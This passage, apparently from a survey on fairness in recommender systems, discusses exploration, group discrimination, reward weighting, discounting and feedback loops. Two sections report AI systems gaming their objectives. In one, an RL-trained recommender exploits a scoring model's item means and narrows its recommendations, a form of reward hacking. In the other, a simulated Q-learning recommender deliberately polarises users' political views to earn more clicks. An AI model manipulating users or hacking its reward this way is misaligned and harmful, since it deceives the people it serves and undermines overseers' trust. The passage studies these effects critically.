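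*Towards Fair Personalization by Avoiding Feedback Loops* (Çapan, Bozal and colleagues, 2020) compares a model that takes into account which options the user was shown with one that ignores this. Both used Thompson sampling to decide what to show a simulated user, who made 10,000 choices, each between two of five options. When one option appeared in every pair, the model that ignored the pairs overestimated its appeal, while the other model did not. In another test, the first 100 choices were all between the user's two least favourite options. The model that took the pairs into account went on to find the two best options, while the model that ignored them still overestimated the options it had shown too often.

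The simulation suits the conditioning model because the simulated user follows exactly the choice rule the model assumes. The user also has fixed tastes, always picks something and ignores the order of the options. Çapan and colleagues acknowledge these simplifications and leave tests with real data and many users to future work.

Conditioning would not prevent the error in the two-item example, where the learner already divides clicks by showings. The learner must also show items again after an unlucky start. Even a model that uses conditioning can underrate an option after an unlucky comparison. In one of the 2020 tests, the user's second-favourite option appeared only alongside the favourite for the first 100 choices, and the model at first rated it too low. Later comparisons chosen by Thompson sampling corrected this.

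### How much exploration is enough

If an item's average reward is fixed, the error in the learner's estimate of it vanishes as the number of showings grows without limit. *On the bias, risk and consistency of sample means in multi-armed bandits* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2019) proves this even when the learner uses the data to choose which items to show and when to stop. Growth in the average number of showings across possible runs is not enough. If the first result decides whether an item is ever shown again, that average can grow forever while some runs leave the item with a single misleading result.

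The $\varepsilon$-greedy rule meets the condition because it never stops showing random items, but its estimates converge slowly when the catalogue is large. If 10% of a million recommendations are random and there are 10,000 items, each item gets about ten random showings. With a click probability of 0.5, an estimate from ten showings has a standard error of about 16 percentage points. New items arrive and tastes change in the meantime, so a real platform may never get close to the limit the theorem describes.

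Sometimes a learner needs no deliberate exploration. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) uses the idea of a decoy to characterise when a greedy learner succeeds. Suppose item A has a click probability of 0.6 and item B has 0.5, but the learner has settled on B. If the learner considers it possible that A's probability is 0.4, nothing it sees while showing B will rule this out. The imagined world in which A has 0.4 and B has 0.5 is a decoy. But if the learner knew that the two probabilities add up to 1.1, it could work out from B's results that A is better.

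Slivkins and colleagues prove that, for any finite set of possible reward patterns, a greedy learner that starts by showing each item once has a positive, though possibly very small, probability of getting stuck forever if a decoy exists. If there is no decoy, the learner's regret, the reward it loses compared with always making the best choice, grows only logarithmically with time. The theory extends to learners that know something about each user. Greedy learning can succeed for them if users are varied enough and rewards follow a simple form, such as a linear one. If the learner assumes only that similar items earn similar rewards, greedy learning fails in almost all cases.

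Regret does not fully measure fairness, however. A greedy learner that permanently drops one of two equally good items has zero regret, but the dropped item's creator loses all future exposure from the system.

### Why small groups stay underestimated

The same mechanism can affect whole groups. In *On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning* (2020), Komiyama and Noda model a series of firms that each hire one worker. Firms see each candidate's group and characteristics, such as exam scores, but learn the candidate's skill only after hiring. For candidate $i$ in group $g(i)$, skill is

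$$y_i=x_i^\top\theta_{g(i)}+\epsilon_i$$

where $x_i$ holds the characteristics, $\theta_{g(i)}$ describes how they relate to skill in that group, and $\epsilon_i$ is unpredictable. All firms share the results of past hires, and each hires the candidate with the highest predicted skill. The firms have no prejudice, and the two groups have the same true $\theta$ and the same distribution of characteristics. The firms don't know this, so they estimate $\theta$ separately for each group.

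Suppose some unlucky early hires make the smaller group look less skilled than it is. If each firm sees one candidate from each group, firms tend to correct the mistake, because the majority candidate is sometimes weak enough that the firm hires the minority candidate anyway, which produces new data. Komiyama and Noda prove that regret over $N$ hires in this setting grows roughly as $\sqrt N$, so the average loss per hire approaches zero.

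When there are many majority candidates, at least one is nearly always good, so firms rarely or never hire the underestimated minority candidate. The theorem for this case assumes one minority candidate per round, a single characteristic and more than $\log_2 N$ majority candidates, where $N$ is the number of hires. For 1,000 hires, ten majority candidates are enough. Under these assumptions, the probability that firms never hire from the minority again after the initial sample shrinks very slowly, if at all, as $N$ grows, and regret grows almost in proportion to $N$. In simulations with two minority candidates per round, this permanent exclusion was rare with two majority candidates and became more common with 10, 30 and 100.

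A video feed resembles the hiring model if each request corresponds to a firm, the candidate videos to workers, and creators from a small language community to the minority. The analogy is imperfect because each firm in the hiring model hires once and gains nothing from what later firms learn, whereas a platform benefits from its own experiments. A recommender may also use one model for all creators, which would let the smaller group benefit from the larger group's data. Sharing data this way would help in Komiyama and Noda's setting, where the groups are identical, but it could create new errors if the same characteristics meant different things in different groups.

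Komiyama and Noda analyse these remedies:

- A subsidy based on UCB pays firms more to hire candidates whose skill is uncertain. It keeps regret to roughly $\sqrt N$, but total payments also grow at about that rate.
- A hybrid subsidy stops once there is enough data for ordinary variation among candidates to keep the learning going. Regret still grows at roughly $\sqrt N$, while the total subsidy hardly grows with $N$.
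- The Rooney Rule, which comes from American football, requires firms to interview at least one minority candidate. It prevents permanent underestimation if interviews are informative, but it can exclude a stronger majority candidate from the final round. In simulations, ending the rule after 100 hires gave lower regret and fairer hiring than having no rule at all.

In a feed, the equivalent of the subsidy would be a ranking bonus for uncertain items, and the equivalent of the Rooney Rule would be a reserved place among the candidates for the final ranking. Komiyama and Noda's argument for temporary measures holds only if the groups are equal and the problem is a lack of data. It would not apply if the reward itself favoured one group.

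### Who bears the cost of exploration

Exploration helps neglected items, but it means showing some users recommendations that the system predicts will be worse. *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation* (Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues, 2018) examines whether one group's presence can increase this burden on another. In its example, an app directs drivers over one of two bridges. The majority, 95% of drivers, can use only the top bridge. Of the minority, 95% can use only the bottom bridge, and the other 5% can use either.

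The app uses a UCB rule, which favours the bridge with less data. If the app serves only the minority, it has little data on the top bridge, so it usually sends drivers with a choice over that one. When the majority joins, the app gets more data on the top bridge and tends to send drivers with a choice over the bottom bridge instead. If the top bridge is better, this raises the minority's total regret from a constant to the order of $\sqrt T$ over $T$ drivers. If the bottom bridge is better, the majority's presence reduces the minority's regret by the same order. Raghavan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always match the better of the minority's outcomes with and without the majority.

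The harm in this example is small in absolute terms. The bridges' rewards differ by $1/\sqrt T$, which is 0.001 for a million drivers. About 2,500 drivers have a choice, and together they lose at most about 2.5 units of reward on average. Baek and Farias (2021), in *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining*, also object that the result depends on choosing the difference to match a fixed number of rounds. They find that one group's presence no longer harms the other if the difference stays fixed while the number of rounds grows without limit.

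A more lasting problem is how a learner that minimises total regret divides that regret between groups. Suppose two groups can both receive an uncertain item whose true value is 0.3. Group 1's best alternative is worth 0.4 and group 2's is worth 0.8, so each trial of the item loses 0.1 with group 1 and 0.5 with group 2. The learner therefore minimises total regret by running every trial on group 1, the group with the worse alternative, and group 2 benefits from the results without bearing any of the loss. *Quantifying the Burden of Exploration and the Unfairness of Free Riding* (2018) shows that a free rider who can observe another learner's trials may keep its own total regret constant, however long the learning lasts.

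Baek and Farias propose dividing the burden of exploration according to how much more each group gains from shared learning than from learning alone. In a case study on dosing the blood thinner warfarin, their method spread these gains more evenly across racial and age groups but slightly increased total regret.

A greedy learner avoids deliberate trials. Raghavan and colleagues show that if users and items vary enough, it performs almost as well as any other algorithm, and the harm from the majority's presence essentially disappears. Without that variety, greedy learning protects current users from experiments but harms creators whose first results were unlucky and later users who would have liked their work.

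## What the reward favours

Even a recommender that predicts every response correctly uses those predictions only to raise its reward. How it treats people therefore depends on how the reward combines results for different users, how much weight it gives later benefits, and whether it relies on another model's scores.

### Adding up users

The objective $J$ averages reward over all users. If group $g$ makes up a share $w_g$ of users and earns an average reward of $J_g$, then

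$$J(\pi)=\sum_g w_g\,J_g(\pi)$$

Suppose a new policy would raise the reward by 1 for each user in a group of 90% and lower it by 5 for each of the other 10%. The average rises by $0.9\times1-0.1\times5=0.4$, so training adopts it. The average would fall only if each member of the smaller group lost more than nine times what each member of the larger group gained. As in the earlier example of comedies and documentaries, the conflict between the groups disappears only if the policy can tell them apart and treat them differently.

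The weights often reflect each group's activity as well as its size, because a system that adds up reward over requests gives more weight to frequent users. If the smaller group made only 5% of requests, the same gain and loss per request would raise the average by 0.7.

The way engineers prepare the training data can also set the weights. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, studied language models that learn to recommend films from Reddit threads, where several people may answer one request. The existing method turned each person's answer into a separate training example, so the 41% of requests that only one person answered made up only about 8% of the examples. The team instead sampled every request equally and rewarded a list for any title that anyone had suggested. In nine of ten comparisons, the improvement was larger when the test also counted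 every request equally. However, the team changed the reward and the sampling together, so the results do not isolate the effect of the weights.

A company can look beyond the average when it tests a change. Saint-Jacques, Sepehri and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness through Experimentation*, describe how LinkedIn measures inequality in its A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product on randomly chosen users. They use the Atkinson index, which for $N$ users with outcomes $y_i$ and average $\mu$ is

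$$A_\varepsilon=1-\frac{1}{\mu}\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_i y_i^{1-\varepsilon}\right)^{1/(1-\varepsilon)}$$

for $\varepsilon\neq1$. A higher $\varepsilon$ gives more weight to the people with the least. The quantity $\mu(1-A_\varepsilon)$ is the equal outcome for everyone that would be as good as the actual, unequal one. Suppose everyone in the example above starts at 10. After the change, 90% have 11 and 10% have 5, so the average is 10.4. The equivalent equal outcome is 10.29 at $\varepsilon=0.5$, which makes the change an improvement, and 9.82 at $\varepsilon=2$, which makes it a loss. The data can't settle which $\varepsilon$ is right.

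The index shows that inequality has risen but doesn't identify who has lost. *Representation-Aware Experimentation* (2022) describes how LinkedIn, which runs hundreds of A/B tests a day, also searches them automatically for groups whose response differs from the average. The search doesn't require guessing these groups in advance.

### The time horizon

A benefit 50 steps away keeps about 0.5% of its value at a discount factor of $\gamma=0.9$ and about 60% at $\gamma=0.99$. This matters for new creators, because giving them exposure often lowers reward now and raises it only later, if at all.

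*Optimizing Long-term Social Welfare in Recommender Systems* (Mladenov, Creager et al., 2020) gives an example with six users and three creators, each of whom needs two viewers per period to stay. If every user gets their best match, the total reward is slightly above 10, but the third creator has only one viewer and leaves. That viewer then gets nothing of value, and the total falls to slightly above 8. If the system instead gives two users a second choice they like almost as much as their first, all three creators stay and the total remains just below 10.

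To see the effect of discounting, suppose that the best matches earn a reward of 10.2 per period until the creator leaves and 8.2 afterwards, while the arrangement that keeps everyone earns 9.8. Suppose also, unlike in the original example, that the creator stays for 50 periods with a single viewer before leaving. Keeping the creator then lowers the reward by 0.4 in each of the first 50 periods and raises it by 1.6 in every later one, so it increases the discounted total only if $\gamma^{50}>0.2$. The best policy therefore keeps the creator at $\gamma=0.99$ and lets the creator leave at $\gamma=0.9$.

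Real creators also seem to respond slowly. *Creator-Side Recommender System* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system on Kuaishou's Kwai app that looks for 200 suitable viewers for each new video. The team gave the system's choices 2% of all exposure and split both creators and users into separate test groups, so that creators in one group could not gain from the other group's viewers. The number of creators posting each day rose gradually and was 2.9% higher by the end of the 21-day test. The team's measures of user satisfaction did not fall.

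An ordinary RL recommender could miss most of this benefit even with $\gamma$ close to 1. Its reward comes from one user's responses, but it may show an encouraged creator's next video to other users, whose clicks count towards different sequences. Many reward horizons are also much shorter than 21 days. Rawat reports that one RL recommender at YouTube used a horizon of 4 to 10 hours.

Researchers usually choose $\gamma$ by testing several values on existing data, and the results vary widely:

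- *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Short Video Recommendation* (2022) tried values from 0.5 to 0.999 and settled on 0.99.
- In *Integrating Offline Reinforcement Learning with Transformers for Sequential Recommendation* (2023), 0.6 worked best for predicting which films people would rate next. On a shopping data set, 0.9 worked best for purchases and smaller values for clicks.
- *Towards Validating Long-Term User Feedbacks in Interactive Recommendation Systems* (2023) found that on public review data, RL models earned less as $\gamma$ rose towards 0.99. It suggests that such data contain hardly any long-term effects to learn.

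Creators in a fixed data set do not react to the policy, so a low $\gamma$ may score better on that data even if a higher one would be better for the platform and its creators.

A longer horizon can also put new work at a disadvantage. According to *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* (2023), engineers at Spotify considered a discount factor of 59/60 for podcast recommendations, which corresponds to about 60 days. They preferred to count engagement over a fixed 60 days because any discount factor would have been an ad hoc choice. A show released last week has no 60-day results, so a system that waits for them can't yet learn whether the show is good.

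*Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025) describes Spotify's solution. A statistical model predicts a show's 60-day result from the engagement seen so far and updates the prediction daily, while Thompson sampling keeps shows with uncertain predictions in circulation. The approach did well in a live test, and Spotify now uses it. The model learns from older shows how early engagement relates to later engagement, so it may at first underrate a show whose audience builds in an unusual way.

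### Scores from another model

Some recommenders, including OneRec, take their reward from another model's scores. A log typically records only the item a user chose next, whereas a scoring model can grade every candidate. *What Gets Hacked in a Collaborative Reward for LLM Recommenders* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that these scores can narrow a policy's recommendations even when the scoring model's own recommendations are varied.

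Their policy was a small language model that read a user's history of Amazon products and generated an identifier for the next one. It first learned to predict the next product in logged histories, and RL then adjusted it. For each user, the policy proposed 16 products, and a frozen model trained on the same kind of histories scored them. Training made products that scored above the average for the 16 more likely and those that scored below it less likely, a method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO).

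The Amazon Beauty data set has 7,819 products and 15,750 test users. When the frozen scorer ranked the products itself, 3,407 different products came first for at least one user. For the policy, the number was 1,317 before RL and 837 afterwards. The policy's accuracy hardly changed. The product that the user chose next was in its top ten for 8.51% of users before RL and 8.43% afterwards.

Average accuracy was stable, but among users whose next product was of middling popularity, it fell from 3.46% to 3.15% on Beauty and from 1.23% to 0.54% on a second data set, Amazon Sports.

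To find the cause, Li and colleagues split each score into two parts:

$$r(u,i)=m(i)+\varepsilon(u,i)$$

The item mean $m(i)$ is the average score of item $i$ across many users' histories, and $\varepsilon(u,i)$ is how far the score for user $u$ departs from that average. For policies trained on different rewards, the table shows how many different products came first and how often the top ten contained the user's next product.

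| Reward used in RL | Beauty: different first products | Beauty: accuracy | Sports: different first products | Sports: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before RL) | 1,317 | 8.51% | 840 | 4.73% |
| Random numbers | 1,313 | 8.49% | 840 | 4.76% |
| Exact match with the logged product | 1,659 | 8.76% | 788 | 4.95% |
| Frozen model's score | 837 | 8.43% | 169 | 4.18% |
| Item mean only | 32 | 3.18% | 15 | 3.06% |
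| Score minus item mean (centering) | 1,830 | 8.13% | 699 | 4.33% |
| Centering and rescaling (standardization) | 1,915 | 8.18% | 1,652 | 4.64% |

RL training with random rewards left the variety almost unchanged, so the training does not cause the collapse by itself. Using the item mean alone as the reward produced an extreme collapse. Doubling the item mean's weight in the full score reduced the number of different first products on Beauty from 837 to 358.

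A scorer that ranks items differently for different users can still train a policy that shows everyone the same item. In an invented example, not from Li and colleagues' paper, ten users can each see either a hit, which scores 0.6 for everyone, or one of ten niche items. Each user is a fan of a different niche item, which scores 0.9 for that user and 0.1 for the other nine. The scorer would therefore rank a different item first for each user. But a policy that picks the right niche item with probability $q$ scores $0.9q+0.1(1-q)=0.1+0.8q$ on average. This is below 0.6 when $q$ is below 0.625, so a policy that is right half the time does better by showing everyone the hit.

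Centering subtracts the item mean. The hit's mean is 0.6, so its reward becomes 0. Each niche item has a mean of $(0.9+9\times0.1)/10=0.18$, so its reward becomes 0.72 for the fan and −0.08 for anyone else. The policy now gains from choosing a niche item whenever $q$ is above 0.1, the success rate of a random guess. However, if the original scores accurately measured enjoyment, a policy with $q=0.3$ would lower average enjoyment from 0.6 to 0.34 by switching from the hit to niche items.

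Li and colleagues estimated each item's mean $\hat m(i)$ and standard deviation $\hat\sigma(i)$ from 4,000 histories. Their two corrected rewards are

$$r_{\text{centered}}=r(u,i)-\hat m(i),\qquad r_{\text{std}}=\frac{r_{\text{centered}}}{\max(s_0,\hat\sigma(i))}$$

Standardization also stops items whose scores vary widely from dominating the reward, and the floor $s_0$ keeps it from inflating scores that hardly vary. The team tested two ways of identifying products on each of two data sets. Across these four settings, centering produced 1.5 to 4.1 times as many different first products as the uncorrected score, and standardization produced 1.6 to 9.8 times as many.

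In three of the four settings, accuracy was also higher than with the uncorrected score. The exception was the version of Beauty in the table, where centering lowered accuracy by 0.3 percentage points. On that version, standardization raised accuracy from 3.15% to 4.01% for users whose next product was moderately popular, but lowered it from 15.56% to 14.16% for those whose next product was very popular. Removing only half of the item mean avoided most of the loss in accuracy. It gave 1,349 different first products, slightly more than before RL, with an accuracy of 8.50%.

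It is unclear how far these results apply to deployed systems, because the team tested language models with between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on fixed review data, without live users. Li and colleagues also point out that wider exposure does not by itself establish fairness to users or sellers.

The variety of recommendations before RL is not a neutral standard either. In *Echoes in Filter Bubble*, Yin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examined three recommenders of this kind that had learned from logged histories, and found that the most popular fifth of items filled more than 97% of the places in the recommendation lists.

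Rewarding only exact matches avoided most of the collapse in Li and colleagues' tests, but it can make long lists of recommendations less accurate. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied this reward on five sets of Amazon reviews in *Better Rankers, Worse Retrievers*. On the office products set, RL raised the share of users whose next product was in the top ten from 16.0% to 16.4%, but lowered the share whose next product was in the top 500 from 52.8% to 47.7%. Many services use such a model to pick hundreds of candidates for a second model to rank, and the second model can't recommend a product that the first one left out.

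The loss arises because the log contains only one next product per user, so training penalises every other proposal as if it were wrong. Products that are plausible for many people but rarely the one in the log are penalised repeatedly, and the model then ranks them lower even for people who would have chosen them. The team identified these products before RL began. Among users whose next product was one of the most heavily penalised, the share who had it in their top 500 fell by 23.4 percentage points. An extra training term that preserved the earlier order of products outside the proposed group reduced this drop to 3.1 points and kept the gain at the top of the list.

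### Making users easier to satisfy

A policy with a long horizon can also raise its reward by changing what users want. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, call it "user tampering" when a recommender learns to influence people's opinions because this brings more engagement later. They argue that the incentive exists whenever recommendations affect opinions, opinions affect later clicks, and clicks earn reward. The incentive remains even when the click records are accurate. A separate problem is that recommendations may change people's tastes even when the system has not learned to exploit the effect.

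Kasirzadeh and Evans tested the idea in a simulation. A recommender shows a user 30 political posts, one at a time, from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source, and gets a reward of 1 for each click. Its only inputs are the number of posts it has shown from each source and the number of those the user clicked. The five simulated users range from strong left to strong right. The strong-left user, for example, clicks left-wing posts with probability 0.4 and the others with probability 0.1. Each time a left-wing or right-wing user sees a post from the opposing side, the simulation multiplies their probability of clicking posts from their own side by a random factor $p$ that averages more than 1, up to a maximum probability of 0.75. The centrist's click probabilities don't change.

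The recommender used Q-learning, which estimates the long-term reward of each action in each state, with $\gamma=0.999$. With left-wing users, it learned a three-stage strategy. It first showed centrist and left-wing posts to identify what the user liked. In roughly the second quarter of the session, it showed mainly right-wing posts, which these users rarely clicked. In the second half, it showed mainly left-wing posts, which they now clicked more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users and showed the centrist user what they already preferred. It used the same strategy with four partisan users it had not been trained on.

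Polarising a user early can increase the total number of clicks. For the strong-left user, showing a right-wing post first instead of a left-wing one reduces the expected clicks from that post by 0.3. If it raises the user's probability of clicking left-wing posts by a fraction $x$, the other 29 posts can bring $29\times0.4x$ extra clicks, which outweighs the loss if $x$ is above about 2.6%. With only five posts left, $x$ would have to exceed 15%, so the recommender polarises the user early. If each right-wing post raised the probability by 10%, seven of them would take it from 0.4 to the 0.75 limit. The session would then average about 18 clicks, compared with 12 from showing only left-wing posts.

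With a discount factor of $\gamma=0.9$, the first right-wing post would have to raise the later click probability by about 9% to be worthwhile. The long horizon that can protect new creators therefore also makes tampering worthwhile when it has a smaller effect on later clicks.

The simulation shows that rewarding clicks can lead a recommender to polarise its users, but not how often real recommenders do so. Kasirzadeh and Evans chose a simple form of Q-learning because it provably converges to the best policy, so the result depends heavily on the assumptions they built into the users. The most important is the size of $p$, and they state only that its average is above 1. They cite studies in which exposure to opposing views increased polarisation, but those studies do not show that a single post makes someone several per cent more likely to click on the next one.

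The experiment also lacks the most direct control. The paper defines a recommender as exploiting tampering if it learns a different policy from the one the same training would produce when recommendations had no effect on preferences, but it does not report training that second policy. The centrist user is a partial substitute, because the recommender stopped showing unpopular posts to the one user it could not change. If the recommender was not exploiting tampering, it is also hard to explain why it would show right-wing posts to people it had already identified as left-wing.

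Kasirzadeh and Evans compared the learned policy with a simple rule that recommends ten posts at random and then recommends only from the source with the highest click rate. The rule earned similar rewards, which they take as evidence that a recommender can do well without tampering. But about three of the ten random posts would come from the side a partisan user opposes, so the rule also polarises users, though by accident. Its reward therefore does not show how well a recommender could do without changing users' opinions.

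Real users may also resist a recommender's influence. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models people who sometimes ignore recommendations to keep their opinions from drifting, and cites psychological theories in which opinions return to a baseline after a temporary change. In the simulation, opinions never drift back. If the effect of a post faded by 10% with each later recommendation, tampering would need an initial effect of 8% to 9%, about the same as with a discount factor of 0.9.

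Small effects are also harder to learn, although a large platform has enough data to detect them. A 2.6% increase would raise the strong-left user's click probability from 40% to about 41%. With about 18,000 recommendations in each of two groups of such users, that difference would be twice its standard error. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022), which presents another simulation of polarisation, lists things still to test, including real user data, noisier responses, beliefs that shift for outside reasons and different horizons.

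*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026), which reports a field experiment, describes how a user's feed can change permanently without any change in the user's taste. A temporary increase in posts on a subject can reveal an interest that the system had underestimated, and the system then keeps showing more posts on it. To show tampering on a live platform, researchers would therefore have to measure users' opinions as well as their clicks.

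## Feedback loops between recommendations, users and retraining

Recommendations can change users' tastes, who keeps using the service, what the system records about those people and which examples it trains on next. A feedback loop forms when later recommendations depend on any of these changes. Any unfairness the loop causes is emergent bias, which cleaning the original log can't prevent.

Some feedback loops reduce errors. A reinforcing loop amplifies a change, while a balancing loop dampens it. Suppose a recommender overrates a video and shows it too often. If the system counts only clicks, the extra showings bring extra clicks and the error grows. If it also counts the people who skipped the video, the extra showings tend to correct the error.

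### Five kinds of loop

*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) sorts loops by the part of the decision process they change. In a recommender, the process starts with a user whose true interest in an item the system can't observe. The system uses features such as past clicks to predict whether the user will click, and it recommends the item if the prediction is high enough. It then adds the user's response to the training data.

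| Loop | What the recommendation changes | Example | Bias it can affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who uses the service | People who get poor recommendations leave | Representation bias |
| Individual | Users' actual interests or opinions | News stories shift a reader's political views | Historical bias |
| Feature | What the system records about users | Viewing time depends on which videos the system offered | Measurement bias |
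| Model | Which examples enter the training data | Only items that the system shows produce responses | Representation bias |
| Outcome | The response itself | A prominent position brings a click from someone with little interest | Measurement bias |

Representation bias means the users or the training data do not reflect the population. Historical bias means the data are accurate but describe inequalities that earlier decisions helped create. Measurement bias means the recorded features or responses misrepresent people's interests, often more for one group than another.

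Several loops can operate at once, and they can be hard to tell apart when people respond strategically. For example, a student who studies harder to get into college changes their actual ability, while one who only practises the entrance test changes what the college can observe. User tampering exploits an individual loop. A model loop keeps a greedy learner from correcting its errors about items that happened to do badly at first.

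### A simulation of each loop

Pagan and colleagues simulated the loops one at a time on a platform with 1,000 users and a single item, such as a video. Each user's interest in the item is a number between 0 and 1. A logistic regression, a simple statistical model, predicts the probability of a click from the share of similar recommendations that the user has clicked. The system recommends the item if this probability is above 0.5 and retrains the model after every round. The simulation uses ordinary retraining rather than RL, but an RL recommender that keeps learning from live users can contain all five loops.

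The users belong to two groups, but the model has no access to group membership. In most of the simulations, average interest in the item is 0.7 for group 1 and 0.3 for group 2.

In the simulation of the sampling loop, users who don't get the recommendation leave. A newcomer replaces each of them, and the probability that the newcomer comes from group 1 equals that group's current share of users. Group 2 was not under-represented at the start, with 504 of the 1,000 users. After 10,000 steps it had 89, and its share then stayed at about that level.

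This decline depends heavily on the difference in interest between the groups. If interest is normally distributed with the standard deviation of 0.15 that the team used, about 91% of group 1 and 9% of group 2 have an interest above 0.5. A platform that drew newcomers equally from both groups and kept only people above 0.5 would also end up with about 9% of its users from group 2. The threshold could therefore explain most of the result, even if newcomers did not resemble existing users. The platform also had only one item to offer, and could have kept both groups with a second item that group 2 preferred.

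In the individual loop, each recommendation increased a user's interest and each missed recommendation reduced it. Users whose interest started above 0.5 became more interested and the rest lost interest, until group 1's average interest was very high and group 2's was very low. This polarisation follows from the assumption that people lose interest in whatever the system does not show them.

In the outcome loop, a recommendation raised the probability of a click by 20%, and the lack of one lowered it by 20%. The model was unbiased at first, but it came to overestimate true interest by about 0.2 in group 1 and underestimate it by about 0.2 in group 2. It had learned to predict clicks, which no longer measured interest because the recommendations had changed them.

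The feature loop gradually corrected a bias in the system's records. Both groups had an average interest of 0.5, but the first records understated group 2's by 0.2. Because later observations were accurate, the error had almost disappeared after 50,000 steps.

That correction needs accurate information about the people the system underestimates, and this information may arrive slowly. In the simulation of the model loop, the system started with no useful knowledge and learned only from people who were recommended the item. Its predictions soon became accurate for group 1 but stayed poor for group 2 much longer. The predictions for group 2 eventually improved because a few of its members had clicked often enough in the past to get the recommendation.

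### How equal items end up unequal

In most of these simulations, the groups differ from the start. A feedback loop can also create inequality between items that are equally good and have identical records. The Pólya urn, a standard model in probability theory, shows how. The urn starts with one red and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this many times.

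In a recommender, the balls correspond to clicks. Items A and B start with one click each, and users who see them are equally likely to click on either. The system shows each item with a probability equal to its share of all clicks so far.

The next click goes to A with probability 1/2. If it does, A has two of the three clicks, so the one after that goes to A with probability 2/3. A therefore gets both of the next two clicks with probability 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. By symmetry, B gets both with probability 1/3, which leaves 1/3 for an even split. The pattern continues. After $n$ new clicks, the probability that A has received $k$ of them is

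$$\binom{n}{k}\frac{k!\,(n-k)!}{(n+1)!}=\frac{1}{n+1}$$

so every split is equally likely. In the long run, A's share settles at a value that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. It ends above 75% a quarter of the time and below 25% another quarter of the time, so half the time one of the two items gets more than 75% of the clicks.

The early clicks matter most. Once there are 1,000 clicks, one more changes A's share by at most about 0.1 percentage points.

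The loop is much weaker when both items start with more clicks. If the platform first showed both items until each had ten clicks, the probability that either would end up with more than 75% of the clicks would fall from 50% to about 2%. The system could also show items in proportion to their click rates (clicks divided by showings). The two rates would then approach the same true value, and the items would be shown about equally often.

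The urn model produces a more unequal split of clicks when the items differ in quality. If users click on A with probability 0.6 and on B with probability 0.5, A's share of the clicks eventually approaches 100%. A smaller difference leads to the same result more slowly.

People can create a similar loop by following one another's choices. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, set up a website where 14,341 participants could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download the ones they liked. Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands. The others entered one of eight separate "worlds", where they also saw how many times earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song. The researchers assigned participants at random, and every song started with no downloads.

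Downloads were more unequal in the eight worlds than among the people who chose independently, and the same song could do well in one world and badly in another. Both effects were stronger in a second experiment, which sorted the songs by downloads instead of arranging them randomly.

Quality still affected how well songs did. The songs most popular among the independent listeners rarely did badly, and the least popular rarely did well, but the rest could finish almost anywhere. Watts later gave the example of a song that ranked 26th among the independent listeners but came first in one world and 40th in another.

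The list in the second experiment worked like a simple recommender that shows everyone the most popular items first. The experiment therefore shows that real listeners can turn small early differences in popularity into large ones. A personalised feed might amplify these differences less, because people would see different songs at the top, or more, because they would see only what the system selects.

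### When interests drift without limit

In the urn model, users' tastes stay the same. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) studies what happens if each recommendation also changes the user's interest in the item. The user's interest after $t$ showings is $\mu_t$, which is positive if the user is interested, negative if not, and has no upper or lower limit. The paper calls interest degenerate if it can move arbitrarily far from where it started.

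In the simplest version, each showing changes interest by a fixed rule:

$$\mu_{t+1}=(1+k)\mu_t+b$$

If $k$ is between −2 and 0, interest settles at $-b/k$, wherever it starts. If $k$ is positive, interest moves away from that point exponentially. With $k=0.1$ and $b=-0.05$, the tipping point is 0.5. A user who starts at 0.6 reaches about 12.2 after 50 showings, and one who starts at 0.4 reaches about −11.2. With $k=-0.1$ and $b=0.05$, both users end up very close to 0.5.

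Jiang and colleagues also proved that when a user's interest changes partly at random, interest in an item that keeps appearing can drift permanently away from its starting level. This happens under a few conditions, mainly that no single change exceeds a fixed size and that, on average, high interest rises further and low interest falls further.

They then simulated five recommenders that each showed a user five items at a time from a pool of 100. A click changed the user's interest in an item by a small step, and a skip changed it by the same amount in the opposite direction. Interests drifted fastest under the recommender that knew the size of each item's step, followed by the one that knew the user's current interests exactly, then Thompson sampling, a UCB rule and random recommendations. All but the random recommender soon concentrated on the five items with the strongest reinforcement.

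A more accurate recommender can make interests drift faster, since it keeps choosing items that the user is likely to click. When the recommender had access to the user's current interests, adding a little exploration noise to its choices sped up the drift, because the noise led it to items that shifted those interests in larger steps. More noise slowed the drift.

Adding new items also reduced the drift, because no single item then had to appear very often. The random recommender stopped the drift when the pool of items grew with the square root of time, and the UCB rule almost stopped it at that rate. Thompson sampling stopped it only when the pool grew in proportion to time. The two recommenders with perfect knowledge caused drift in every case.

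The model describes what would happen if real interests followed these rules, but it doesn't show that they do. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that interests are hidden and that researchers would need a good way to measure them. In their simulation, about half the items had a negative step, so a click lowered interest, as if the user were getting tired of the item. High interest in such an item tends to fall and low interest tends to rise. The theorem on permanent drift therefore doesn't apply to these items, although Jiang and colleagues say that interest in every item drifts without limit.

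### Retraining on the system's own recommendations

Users' behaviour can become more uniform even if their tastes never change. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulated 100 users with fixed preferences. Each user chose one item per round, based on what they liked and how high the system ranked each item.

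The team measured how similar two users' choices had become by dividing the number of items both had chosen by the number at least one had chosen. If each had chosen 50 items and 20 were the same, the result would be 20/80, or 0.25. People with similar tastes should make some of the same choices, so the team compared the result with that under an ideal recommender that knew everyone's preferences.

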